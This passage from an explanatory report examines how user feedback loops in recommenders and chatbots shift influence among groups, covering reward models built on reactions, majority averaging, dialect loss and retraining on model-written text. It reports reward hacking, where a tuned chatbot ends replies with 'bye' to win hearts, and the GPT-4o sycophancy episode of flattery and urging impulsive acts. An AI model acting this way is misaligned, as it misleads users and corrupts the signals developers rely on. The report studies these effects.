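A recommender also distributes attention among the people who make or sell things. Unlike a group of users, which loses influence when its members stop reacting, a creator loses influence when the recommender stops showing their work, even if the few people who find it like it very much.

Barlacchi and colleagues tested eight recommenders on simulated Amazon shoppers. With one of them, the Gini coefficient for purchases across all items rose from 0.71 when shoppers ignored recommendations to 0.95 when they always followed them. Among a sample of items, raising the adoption rate from 20% to 80% increased coffee sales by 36% and reduced sales of electrical outlets by 86%. A simpler recommender, which suggests items similar to past purchases, moved some demand towards less popular goods. On Last.fm, where listeners' tastes overlap much less, concentration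 changed little.

In the tests by Park and colleagues, two systems that used language models to write profiles or generate extra training data favoured popular items more than users' real choices did. The system in which the language model made the recommendations itself did not, but between 4% and 13% of its recommendations were for things that don't exist, such as a made-up film. Each one takes a place in the list that could have gone to a real creator's work.

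Restaurants fared worst. Weng and colleagues found that, across the four metropolitan areas, 21% to 71% of restaurants ended up with no visits from simulated residents when the recommender was retrained weekly, compared with 5% to 30% when it was trained only once. Retraining caused more than half of the loss under every algorithm. Each weekly update used only the previous four months of visits, so a restaurant that went four months without a visit dropped out of the data and the recommender could no longer suggest it.

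These restaurants did not necessarily go out of business, because the simulated residents were a small sample of the population and, in the main runs, followed a recommendation on every trip to eat out. When Weng and colleagues let residents ignore some recommendations, fewer restaurants went unvisited. Restaurants were most likely to go unvisited in neighbourhoods that had few visits to begin with. Those in poorer neighbourhoods also went unvisited more often, but that link was much weaker. An increase of one standard deviation in a neighbourhood's activity cut the odds that a restaurant went unvisited by 48%, compared with 8% for the same increase in income.

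Recommendations that help users may hurt businesses. In Boston, ranking restaurants by the visits of similar people brought segregation well below its actual level but left 62% of restaurants unvisited, because it sent everyone to the same places. This conflict is not inevitable, since a neural recommender called LightGCN produced the same level of segregation and left only 18% unvisited, though it was less accurate on past visits.

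Weng and colleagues tested a remedy that works with any of the algorithms. It replaces each restaurant's score with a weighted average of the original score and a bonus, which is larger for restaurants that fewer people have visited recently:

new score = (1 − λ) × original score + λ × bonus.

The bonus is based on 1/log(2 + *n*), where *n* is the number of residents who visited in the previous four months, and both parts are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The weight λ for each algorithm was the largest that lowered accuracy on past visits by no more than 15%. In Boston, the number of unvisited restaurants fell by between 54% and 75%. Segregation fell by between 4% and 14% under three algorithms and rose by 1% under the fourth.

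A more personalized version, which matched each person's recommendations to the share of less popular places among their own past visits, had little effect. It changed the number of unvisited restaurants by between −9% and +1%. Most people's histories contain few such places, so a list that matches those histories also contains few. For the same reason, personalization may be a limited remedy for users. If a group's past choices reflect what the recommender used to show it, matching those choices more closely will preserve the old pattern.

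The bonus also depends only on how popular a restaurant is, not on who owns it or where it is. It helps businesses in poor neighbourhoods only to the extent that they have few visitors, and it can shift customers from a popular restaurant in a rich district to an obscure one next door. To protect a particular group of creators, a service has to build a minimum level of exposure for that group into the ranking.

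## Language models tuned on users' reactions

A recommender chooses among existing items, so its developers can count how people reacted to each one. A chatbot usually writes a reply that nobody has seen before, so its developers need a reward model, trained on clicks on past replies, that can score a new reply from the text of the conversation. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chatbot to write replies with higher scores. People who never react, or who have left, contribute nothing to those scores.

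### How a heart symbol becomes a reward

Companies have usually collected preferences from paid annotators, who compare replies according to written guidelines. Han and colleagues argue that ordinary users may want something different, so they added Love reactions to the annotators' judgments. Users of Meta's chatbot leave this reaction by holding a finger on a message and picking the heart.

Han and colleagues trained the reward model on a million replies, each with up to ten earlier turns of conversation. Only about one message in a thousand receives a heart, so they over-represented replies with hearts, which made up 100,000 of the million examples. Collecting that many hearts takes roughly 100 million messages. The other 900,000 replies had no heart and counted as negative examples, whatever the user thought of them.

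The model scored loved replies higher than unloved ones in about 85% of pairs that were not in its training data. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the rate of Love reactions. But it was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones. It also sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users tend not to love them.

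Han and colleagues then tuned three versions of a chatbot based on Meta's Llama 3. For each prompt, the chatbot wrote four replies and learned from the one with the highest score. Helpfulness and safety each had a reward model based on annotators' judgments. Their weights were 0.7 and 0.3 in all three versions, and only the weight on predicted Love reactions varied. In a live test, users got one of the three versions at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts. The helpfulness column shows average scores from the helpfulness reward model.

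| Version | Weight on predicted Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The farewells are an example of reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without improving what the score is meant to measure. People often use a heart to end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The aggressive version learned to close with phrases like "bye, sending love!" and sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. Both tuned versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

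Han and colleagues measured the link between first-day Love reactions and retention as an odds ratio, where the odds of staying are the share of users who stay divided by the share who leave. The odds of staying were 8% higher, a ratio of 1.08, when the share of messages that a user loved was ten percentage points higher. The ratio was 1.05 for thumbs-up and 0.93 for thumbs-down. If half of all users normally stay, a ratio of 1.08 corresponds to about 52% staying.

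These are correlations, and people who liked the chatbot from the start may both react more and stay longer. The analysis controlled for how many prompts people sent and how often they generated images on the first day, but not for how much they already liked the product. The live test could have shown whether tuning for hearts improves retention, but Han and colleagues report its effect on reactions, not on retention. Even if hearts did make people stay, the aggressive version would raise the odds of staying by only about 0.02%. It raised the share of loved messages from 0.1% to 0.128%, or 0.028 percentage points, whereas the odds ratio is for a difference of ten percentage points.

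### Thumbs-up and the sycophancy episode

OpenAI used a similar signal to train an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model, which it finished releasing on April 25, 2025. The new version was noticeably sycophantic, flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

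The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in a live test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response. By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first public explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) on the company's forum, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

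The episode is good evidence that users' reactions can change a deployed chatbot in ways its developers did not intend, although OpenAI did not separate the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes. It doesn't show whether groups of users were affected differently, because OpenAI did not report how different kinds of users rated the model or whether any of them left.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude gave a higher share of thumbs-up than average to conversations that could distort their beliefs, value judgments or actions. A reply might, for example, confirm a user's belief that someone is persecuting them. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice and showed signs of regret, but a reward model trained on immediate reactions would usually not account for regret that comes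 later. A reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged the potentially distorting replies. Developers can therefore avoid some of the bias in raw ratings, though this reward model did not reverse it.

Another team at Meta decided against using reactions directly as a reward. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team found that users often give a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to the clarifying questions before it, so a reward model trained on these ratings favours long answers over questions. Thumbs-up also cluster at the end of conversations, where flattery is common. The team therefore took its main reward from trained annotators and used predicted reactions only to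 help select examples for an earlier stage of training.

Using annotators' preferences did not remove the risk of over-optimization. Nie and colleagues used a reward model to compare the 12th version's replies to user prompts with the previous version's. The new replies scored higher 70.7% of the time, the highest rate for any version. Yet in the live test, activity among chatbot users fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a rate above 65% as a warning of over-optimization.

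### Who reacts

A heart requires a user both to like a reply and to bother reacting to it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, express this as

Y = Y* × T,

where Y* is 1 if the user likes the reply, T is 1 if the user acts on that opinion, and Y is the reaction that developers see. When Y is 0, the user may have disliked the reply or may simply have said nothing. The chance of acting also varies, which creates selection bias. People often copy a useful factual answer into a document, for example, but rarely copy a line of casual conversation, however much they enjoyed it. A model trained on copying would then undervalue conversation.

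Wang and colleagues correct for this by estimating two probabilities for each reply, that a user would like it and that a user would react to it. Their method then counts each silence as partly approval and partly disapproval, in proportion to those estimates. They prove that the result is unbiased if the estimates are right. The method also improved reward models in tests where they hid some known preferences to imitate silent users. But the estimates depend only on the prompt and the reply. If older people react less often than younger people to the same replies, and nothing in their prompts reveals their age, the method treats their silence the same as anyone else's. It also cannot recover the opinions of people who no longer use the service.

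How much people react depends on what they use a chatbot for. In their live test, Han and colleagues found that among the ten most common types of conversation, Love reactions rose most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. People in the training data also gave the most Love reactions in these types of conversation. A group that mainly asks factual questions would give few Love reactions and might benefit little from a warmer tone, but would still bear some of the loss in helpfulness.

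Han and colleagues do not break down the results by age, sex, language or any other demographic group, and the live test was too small to show much about minorities. At a rate of one heart per thousand replies, a million prompts produced about 1,000 hearts for the baseline and 1,280 for the aggressive version. A group that sent 5% of the prompts would have given about 50 and 64 of those hearts if it had responded like everyone else. A difference of 14 could easily be due to chance, so even a group that disliked the new tone might not have stood out.

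Written praise is no more representative. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied remarks such as "great job" in two public collections of chatbot conversations. Praise was rare and complaints were common in the 109 conversations that they and earlier researchers labelled by hand. In larger samples, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen prompts. When the researchers read them, they found that people often praised a chatbot for answering a request it should have refused. Training on praise would therefore give more influence to people who try to get around safety rules.

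The design of the feedback tool also affects who uses it. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) examined 32 generative AI products and found that feedback tools were often hard to find and used unclear terms. Unclear terms could especially hinder people with limited English or little experience of such products, though the study did not compare how often different groups give feedback. Sharma and colleagues warn that people who rate Claude's replies select themselves, so their ratings do not represent its users as a whole. None of these studies measures how much reaction rates differ between demographic groups, which is needed to work out how much influence each group loses.

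### Whose taste wins the average

Even if everyone reacted, a single reward model would combine groups that want different things. Suppose that 80 out of 100 users prefer reply A to reply B and the other 20 prefer B, perhaps because A is chatty and B is brief. Everyone votes for their own favourite. The standard method for learning from such votes, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each reply a reward r and assumes that

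P(A wins) = e<sup>r<sub>A</sub></sup> / (e<sup>r<sub>A</sub></sup> + e<sup>r<sub>B</sub></sup>).

Since A wins 80% of the votes, r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub> = ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. The reward model would learn the same difference if all 100 users mildly preferred A and each chose it four times out of five.

Reinforcement learning then looks for a policy π, the chatbot's rule for choosing replies, that maximizes the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model π<sub>ref</sub>. The penalty is b × KL(π‖π<sub>ref</sub>), where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the probabilities of the replies have changed. The best policy satisfies

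π(A)/π(B) = [π<sub>ref</sub>(A)/π<sub>ref</sub>(B)] × e<sup>(r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>)/b</sup>.

If the starting model is neutral, the first ratio is 1 and the policy favours A by 4<sup>1/b</sup> to 1. At b = 1, the chatbot matches the vote and gives reply B a fifth of the time. At b = 0.5, it favours A by 16 to 1, so the majority gets its preferred reply 94% of the time and the minority 6%. A smaller b means stronger optimization. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes how stronger optimization pushes a model further from its starting behaviour and towards replies with high rewards.

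Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove that a single reward model learns an average of the groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share of the feedback. With two groups, if the minority supplies 20% of the feedback, the average lies 80% of the way from its preferences to the majority's. In one experiment, they tuned a language model on film reviews for two invented groups, a majority that cared only about positive sentiment and a minority that cared only about brevity. The tuned model's text was very positive but not brief, even though text can be both. They propose training for the worst-served group instead.

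Data from real people show a similar problem. Frik and colleagues summarize a 2024 survey by Kirk and colleagues, in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated conversations with 21 language models, and average scores concealed the preferences of minority groups. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) notes that the losses add up for someone whose tastes are unusual in several respects. Suppose a user belongs to a 20% minority on formality, length and tone, and the chatbot makes each choice separately at b = 0.5. That user gets a reply that matches all three preferences about once in 4,900 attempts (17³), while someone in the majority on all three gets one 83% of the time.

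The example assumes that nothing in the conversation indicates who prefers B. But a reward model also takes the prompt into account, so if people who want brief replies write brief prompts, it can learn to reward brevity for them and chattiness for others. Such clues don't always help. When people wrote to Meta's characters in Hindi, the model often answered in English, and Nie and colleagues found that their reward model favored English replies to Hindi prompts. They collected more comparisons to correct the reward model and added training examples based on the failures. On a deliberately difficult test, replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%. The team could fix this fault because it was easy to see. A preference that people never state, or one linked to dialect rather than language, would be harder to notice.

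### What changes when people leave

Suppose half of the minority now stops using the chatbot, leaving 80 users who prefer A and 10 who prefer B. Votes now favour A by 8 to 1, so the reward gap rises to ln 8, or about 2.08. If the developers again start from a neutral model, the policy favours A by 8<sup>1/b</sup> to 1, which is 64 to 1 at b = 0.5. The table shows how often the remaining minority users get the reply they want.

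| Penalty strength b | Before anyone leaves | After half the minority leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 26% |
| 1 | 20% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 5.9% | 1.5% |
| 0.25 | 0.4% | 0.02% |

This is disparity amplification, but under strong optimization, most of the harm happens before anyone leaves. At b = 0.25, the minority's service is already so poor that departures can hardly make it worse. A developer who waited for user numbers to fall would notice the problem too late. The disparity can also grow without departures. If all 20 members of the minority stayed but voted half as often as everyone else, the votes would again run 8 to 1.

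The disparity can also grow even if the same people keep using the chatbot and voting. If developers started each round of tuning from the previous round's model and retrained on the same votes, the ratios would multiply. At b = 0.5, A would lead by 16 to 1 after one round and 256 to 1 after two. Nie and colleagues describe training that starts from the general-purpose model Llama 3.1, which avoids this direct compounding.

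When users leave, developers stop receiving their conversations as well as their reactions. Nie and colleagues drew their training prompts from conversations with users, and recent conversations worked best. In a live test, a model tuned on prompts from users of the latest version produced 10.6% more activity per active user than one tuned on older prompts. Developers therefore have a reason to rely on recent data, which doesn't include people who left last year.

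The conversations a chatbot is trained on influence it even when nobody reacts to them. Nie and colleagues tried to reduce emojis by hiding them from the reward model. The average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chatbot imitated the style of earlier turns in those conversations. If brief conversations became rarer in the training data, the chatbot might become less brief for the same reason.

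The way developers sample conversations determines whether a shrinking group of users also makes up less of the training data. Nie and colleagues adjusted their samples by region, language and other characteristics to match either actual traffic or a preset target. Matching traffic reduces the group's share of the next model's training data, while a fixed target maintains that share as long as enough members remain to supply conversations.

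### Which steps researchers have observed

The evidence is much stronger for the early steps of the loop than for the later ones.

| Step | Evidence from chatbots | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Users' reactions change how the next version behaves | Live test by Han and colleagues; account of the GPT-4o update by OpenAI | Shown |
| People who react differ from those who don't | Differences by type of conversation and prompt | Shown for uses of the chatbot, inferred for demographic groups |
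| A single reward favours the majority's taste | Proof and experiments by Chakraborty and colleagues | Shown in theory and with invented groups |
| Badly served groups leave or react less | Correlation between reactions and retention among individuals | Inferred |
| Their absence makes the next version worse for those who stay | The averaging calculation, and the advantage of recent conversations | Inferred |

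Live tests by chatbot companies could help show whether users leave, but the published ones report averages over all users. Seven of the eight versions that Nie and colleagues released after the public launch increased engagement, and the best raised the share of time periods in which the average user was active by 8.8%. If all users had been equally active before, the average would rise by the same amount if nine in ten became 12% more active and the rest became 20% less active. Each test also lasted only seven days, whereas listeners in the Pandora experiment took more than a year to respond fully to extra ads.

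The loop may also be weaker for chatbots than the averaging example suggests, because users' reactions are rarely the only reward. Annotators supplied most of the reward in both of Meta's systems, and their preferences stay in the data when users leave. This protects a minority of users only if the annotators share its tastes. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* cites studies in which reward models often mispredicted the preferences of minority annotators even when they predicted the majority's well.

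Sharma and colleagues come closest to describing the full loop in a deployed chatbot. They found that, among more than 500,000 rated conversations with Claude from late 2024 to late 2025, the share that could distort people's beliefs, values or actions grew. They suggest that new releases may have changed who used Claude, who rated it and how people behaved, but they cannot tell these explanations apart with their data. For example, more vulnerable people may have joined or begun rating conversations, or existing users may have become more willing to discuss their problems.

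## Language models trained on users' text

Companies can train a chatbot on what its users write as well as on how they react to its replies. Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on new text, can use users' conversations and public posts. People can therefore influence the next model even if they never rate a reply. But some of this text comes from language models, because stored conversations include the chatbot's replies and people post messages that a chatbot helped them write.

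### Whose conversations companies use

OpenAI uses ChatGPT conversations as training data unless the user opts out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. If a user who has opted out rates a reply, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation. Since October 2025, Anthropic has required users of Claude's Free, Pro and Max plans to choose whether to allow training, as it announced in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). The German news site heise online treated this as an opt-out in *Opt-out required*, because people have to object if they don't want Anthropic to use their chats. Neither company trains on business customers' conversations by default.

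According to a Google privacy notice updated in May 2026, the company uses Gemini chats to improve its AI models, and users can prevent most of this by changing an activity setting. In the March 2025 version, the setting was on by default for adults and off for people under 18. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta trains on European users' public posts and conversations with its chatbot unless they opt out. The US fact-checking site PolitiFact found in November 2025 that people who post publicly or use the chatbot cannot opt out, presumably under the rules for American users.

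These rules affect which groups supply text. If training on teenagers' text is off by default, they supply a smaller share of the data however much they use the chatbot. A group that distrusts the company and opts out more often than others would also lose influence, even if its members use the chatbot just as much as before.

### How a dialect can lose its share of the text

When a language model is trained on its users' text, a group's share of that text affects how well the model handles the group's dialect or language. That affects how much the group uses the model, which determines its share of the text in the next round of training.

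Suppose a company trains on a million conversations, 100,000 of them with speakers of a dialect. These speakers write in the dialect half the time and in Standard English the other half. Each conversation contains 100 words from the user and 300 from the chatbot, which always replies in Standard English. The dialect then makes up 5% of users' words but only 1.25% of all the words in the conversations.

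The next model handles the dialect poorly. Some speakers leave, which reduces the group's conversations by a fifth, and in a quarter of the remaining dialect conversations people switch to Standard English. The number of dialect conversations falls from 50,000 to 30,000, and dialect falls to 0.77% of all words. The amount of dialect text has therefore fallen by two-fifths, twice the drop in the group's conversations.

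A second loop operates even if nobody leaves, because the chatbot's replies become part of the training text. In the first round, they had already reduced dialect from 5% of the text to 1.25%. Dialect's share also falls outside the chatbot when dialect speakers publish posts that it drafted for them. They still appear in the data as authors, but less of the writing is their own. Developers also often train a chatbot to produce only the replies, with the user's words as context, so it learns little about writing the dialect from users who write in it.

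No study has followed a real group through all of these steps, but Hashimoto and colleagues simulated the first loop with an autocomplete system for African American English. The next section describes their simulation.

### Standard replies to dialect speakers

Real chatbots' replies nearly fit the example's assumption. In *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) studied ten families of open language models whose developers had released a version after each stage of post-training, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The team wrote 287 requests in Standard American English and in six other varieties: British, Australian and Appalachian English, African American English, Singlish (colloquial Singapore English) and Nigerian Pidgin.

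For each variety, they measured *D*, the share of places in a text where a dialect form was possible and the writer used it. Their convergence ratio is

[D(replies to dialect requests) − D(replies to standard requests)] / [D(dialect requests) − D(standard requests)].

The measure is 1 if the replies differ as much as the requests do, and 0 if the replies don't differ. Phrases copied from the request do not count. For varieties with too few such places, the study used the number of dialect forms per 100 words instead.

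In one model, OLMo-2-7B, the ratio for British spelling fell from 0.17 before post-training to 0.06 after the model had learned from pairs of preferred and rejected replies. For African American English, it fell from 0.02 to nearly zero. Post-training removed little African American English from the replies because the original model hardly used it. The trained model could still produce the dialect on request. When Kou and colleagues asked it to reply in the user's variety, it used African American English features at 57% of their rate in authentic text.

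Five deployed chatbots behaved similarly towards African American English, with ratios of at most 0.009. But their ratios for Nigerian Pidgin were between 0.12 and 0.50, so replies in standard English are not inevitable.

A model's replies can look similar despite differences in what it has learned. Kou and colleagues measured how much preference training raised the probability of a reply that matched the user's variety, compared with the same reply in Standard English. In all ten families, the increase was larger for British and Australian spelling than for African American English and Singlish, after adjustment for reply length and initial probability. However, they chose this test after registering their plan, and the planned analysis gave a clear result in only two families. The British and Australian replies also differed from Standard English in spelling, while the others differed in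 grammar and vocabulary, so the dialects' social status may not be the cause.

Automatic detectors flagged dialect in only 0.81% of the prompts in the preference data for OLMo-2-7B and 0.64% of those for another model, Tülu 3. The true shares may be lower because the detectors tended to flag too many user requests.

Adding more dialect examples was not enough to fix the problem. Kou and colleagues retrained a smaller model, OLMo-2-1B, with extra pairs in which the preferred reply was in African American English or Singlish. Adding 20,000 pairs (14% of the data) had no measurable effect. With 60,000 (a third of the data), the model began to match users' dialect, but it also put dialect into replies to people who wrote Standard English. In one run, its replies used Singlish features at more than nine times the user's rate.

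Their remedy, *calibrated accommodation pairs*, also takes up a third of the preference data but uses three kinds of comparison:

- for a dialect speaker, a reply with about as much dialect as the request beats a standard reply;
- for a dialect speaker, that same reply beats an exaggerated one with dialect in every sentence;
- for someone who writes Standard English, a standard reply beats the exaggerated one.

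This raised the convergence ratio by 0.17 on dialect features absent from the training pairs, compared with 0.04 for the simpler pairs. The ratio also rose by 0.15 for Nigerian Pidgin and Appalachian English, which the pairs did not cover. Replies to people who wrote Standard English had no detectable increase in dialect features.

But the method failed three of the five tests that Kou and colleagues set in advance. Replies in African American English used only 17% as many trained features as the user did, the model did not adjust well when the amount of dialect in a request changed, and it kept using some dialect even when asked for Standard English. Using a larger model, Qwen3-8B, raised the 17% figure by less than two percentage points. Some speakers may not want a chatbot to imitate them, and Kou and colleagues argue that speakers should be the ones to decide.

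### When bias stays within a limit

If a company trains on replies like these, each model may move the data further from what people write. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) shows when this drift stays bounded. In the paper's setup, each round adds *m* new examples from people and *k* from the current model, and the developers retrain on everything collected so far. The paper defines bias as any statistic of the model's outputs, such as the share of photographed people it labels as women.

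The limit depends on calibration, which here means that a model's outputs have about the same bias as its training data. Suppose each model adds at most δ to the bias in its data. Taori and Hashimoto prove that, if δ does not grow as the data set grows, no later model's bias can differ from that of the human data by more than

δ × (m + k)/m.

The limit follows from a simple calculation. Suppose the model supplies a fraction k/(m + k) of the new training data and people supply the rest. If *B* is the extra bias in the data after many rounds and δ is the calibration error, the model's own examples have extra bias B + δ, so the bias in the data stops changing when B = (B + δ) × k/(m + k). This gives B = kδ/m, so the model's extra bias reaches the limit B + δ = (m + k)δ/m. If people supply half of the new data, the limit is twice the calibration error, and if they supply a fifth, it is five times.

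The way a model chooses its outputs affects δ. For example, a set of photographs might show female health workers, two-thirds of them nurses and one-third doctors, with nothing in the pictures to tell them apart. A model that always picks the more likely label classifies them all as nurses, so the next data set contains too many nurses. A model that samples labels in proportion to their probabilities classifies about two-thirds of them as nurses, which keeps the proportions the same.

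Taori and Hashimoto tested the theory on images and text. In an image set where half the pictures showed dogs, the model was well calibrated, and the share it labelled as dogs rose by less than one percentage point over 90 rounds. The table shows two harder tasks, one using photographs of activities in which the original labels were about 70% female, and the other using sentence endings written by a GPT-2 language model.

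| Task | New data from the model | Measure | First model | Last model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling people in photographs | 50% | Share labelled female | 90% | 95% |
| Labelling people in photographs | 80% | Share labelled female | 90% | 97% |
| Finishing sentences by sampling words | 80% | Quotation marks per text | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Finishing sentences by searching for the likeliest text | 80% | Quotation marks per text | 2.5 | 5.7 |

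Most of the error in the photograph labels appeared before any feedback, when the first model turned a 70% majority into 90%. Human data did little to correct it. When half of the new examples came from people, 60% of the training set still had human labels after 16 rounds, yet the share labelled female reached 95%. In activities where most people were men, the share labelled male rose.

The quotation marks were a sign of repetitive text. Taori and Hashimoto reduced the final number of quotation marks from 5.7 to 0.8 by training the language model until it had nearly memorized its data, which makes its outputs resemble samples from those data. But this also made the model far worse at predicting new text, raising its perplexity (lower is better) from 32 to 599. Sampling words reduced the number of quotation marks slightly further without making predictions so much worse.

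The theorem assumes that people keep submitting the same kinds of input in the same proportions. It therefore applies to the feedback loop in which model-written text replaces human text, but not to the one in which badly served users leave.

### What happens to groups over many generations

Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, simulated several of these effects together, using images rather than text. Two of their four data sets contain digits, which they coloured to create two artificial groups. The classifier had to tell digits below 5 from the rest. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the classifier predicted whether a face had the label "attractive", and the groups were men and women. In FairFace, the classifier predicted gender, and the groups were defined by race and age.

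In the first experiment, each classifier learned from labels that the previous one had assigned. Accuracy on the digits fell by 10% to 15% over 40 generations. On the harder set of digits, the gap between the groups' error rates grew by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. FairFace accuracy started at only 57%, little better than guessing, and fell to chance within ten generations.

In the second experiment, each image generator learned from its predecessor's images, and new classifiers learned from the results. With the CelebA dataset, the smaller group eventually disappeared from the generated images. With FairFace, the images deteriorated but the groups stayed balanced. Wyllie and colleagues conclude that it is hard to predict which groups will come to dominate.

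Developers could easily miss the damage. When Wyllie and colleagues tested each classifier against its predecessor's labels instead of the original ones, it appeared almost perfectly accurate and fair.

Their remedy draws on *algorithmic reparation*, a framework that directs benefits towards people harmed by past discrimination. They simulated it by giving every combination of group and label an equal quota in each batch of training examples. The algorithm chooses each batch from a pool only a quarter to a third larger, so it cannot always fill the quotas. For example, with four combinations, a batch of 100 and a pool of 125, each quota is 25. If the pool contains only ten examples of one combination, the algorithm uses all ten and fills the other 15 places with random examples.

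In the chain of classifiers, this made results fairer on three of the four data sets. It failed on FairFace because the first generator produced too few usable faces from six of the seven racial groups. Choosing the same few examples repeatedly can also spread any errors in their labels.

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, ran a similar test on text with a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They first trained it on 27,752 human-written biographies of people in 28 professions. In each later round, the model wrote new biographies and then trained on them. In one version of the test, the model continued the opening words of human-written biographies, so people had written nearly half of the text. In the other, it wrote whole biographies after seeing three human-written examples.

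The gender gap in the table summarizes how differently the model recognized men's and women's professions. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%.

| Round | Gender gap, human openings | MMLU, human openings | Gender gap, whole texts by model | MMLU, whole texts by model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 42.1% | 13.2 | 42.1% |
| 1 | 15.8 | 42.0% | 16.4 | 40.6% |
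| 2 | 15.4 | 39.5% | 18.8 | 38.8% |
| 3 | 15.9 | 35.5% | 15.6 | 29.2% |
| 4 | 20.4 | 33.8% | 13.9 | 26.9% |
| 5 | 19.4 | 32.1% | 13.5 | 24.6% |

Proskurina and colleagues argue that fairness declines before general ability does. The first round supports this, since the gap grew while the MMLU score barely changed. The evidence from later rounds is less clear. When the model wrote whole biographies, the gap returned almost to its starting level, but by then its MMLU score was no better than guessing and it had become worse at recognizing professions. Existing associations mostly became stronger. For example, the model became relatively worse at recognizing male nurses and female professors.

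Perplexity improved throughout, but Proskurina and colleagues measured it on each round's own training text. The improvement may mean only that model-written biographies are easier to predict. The study concerns gender in English biographies, so it doesn't show what would happen to a small language community.

### Whether human text protects small groups

Developers can slow the drift by collecting fresh human text, filtering out model-written text, or mixing old data with new. Proskurina and colleagues cite several studies in which keeping enough human data prevented or reduced the general loss of quality. But in their own experiment, the gender gap grew even though people had written nearly half of the text.

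A limit on average drift may not protect a small group. Suppose a dialect makes up 1% of the text, each model changes that share by at most half a percentage point, and models write 80% of new text. Taori and Hashimoto's formula limits the total change to 2.5 points, which is more than the dialect's entire share, so the dialect could disappear without exceeding the limit.

It also matters which groups write the human text. If people write half of all new text, the formula multiplies the calibration error by two. But if a small group uses a chatbot to write nine-tenths of its posts, applying the formula to that group's text alone gives a factor of ten. A company could meet an overall target for human text even if a model wrote most of this group's text.

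Filtering removes model-written text but does not bring back the people who have left. In the dialect example, deleting the chatbot's replies would raise the dialect's share in the second round from 0.77% to about 3.1%, still below the original 5% of users' words. The company can easily delete the replies because it knows which words its chatbot wrote, but posts are harder to filter unless the model marks its output. Taori and Hashimoto report that Google researchers began watermarking machine translations to keep their translation system from training on its own output. A filter for text quality could also do harm if it classified dialect as bad writing.

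Old text preserves the words of people who have left, but its influence fades as the company adds new text. If a dialect makes up 5% of the first round's text and none of the next nine equal rounds, its share of the total falls to 0.5%. Giving the first round half of the total weight would raise that share to 2.5%. However, old text won't reflect later changes in the dialect, and privacy rules limit how long companies can keep it. Anthropic, for example, keeps conversations for five years if users allow training, and doesn't use deleted conversations in future training.

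Fresh human data can also reflect which users have already left. Wyllie and colleagues simulated this by letting the previous model's predictions determine the mix of groups in the real half of the data. The real data greatly slowed the decline in quality, but the imbalance between groups still grew. Setting quotas for each group reduced the imbalance, whereas random sampling from current users would have reproduced it.

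Model-written text can even help under-represented groups if developers design it for them. In *CultureConverse*, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) generated 274,295 practice conversations about everyday problems in East and Southeast Asia, such as arranging a Malaysian Chinese tea ceremony in a hotel. They sampled evenly from 58 regional and cultural identities instead of in proportion to each identity's share of chatbot traffic. They also gave the generating model relevant Wikipedia passages and a list of local taboos. Fine-tuning a model on the best 27,860 conversations improved its help with such problems and its scores on separate tests of cultural knowledge. Unlike training a model on its own replies, this method added information from outside the model. It would probably benefit communities less if little has been written about them.

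## Training for the worst-served group

In average-loss training, a group loses influence when its members leave. Training for whichever group has the highest error avoids this. Developers can do that directly if they know each user's group, but many services don't record this information. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore propose distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which minimizes the model's loss under the worst reweighting of the data within a set limit and needs no group labels.

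### How DRO protects groups without labels

A reweighting makes some examples count for more than others. Write P for the distribution of the current data, Q for the reweighted version, and *w* for the weight of each example. The weights average 1 over P. The chi-squared divergence measures how far Q is from P:

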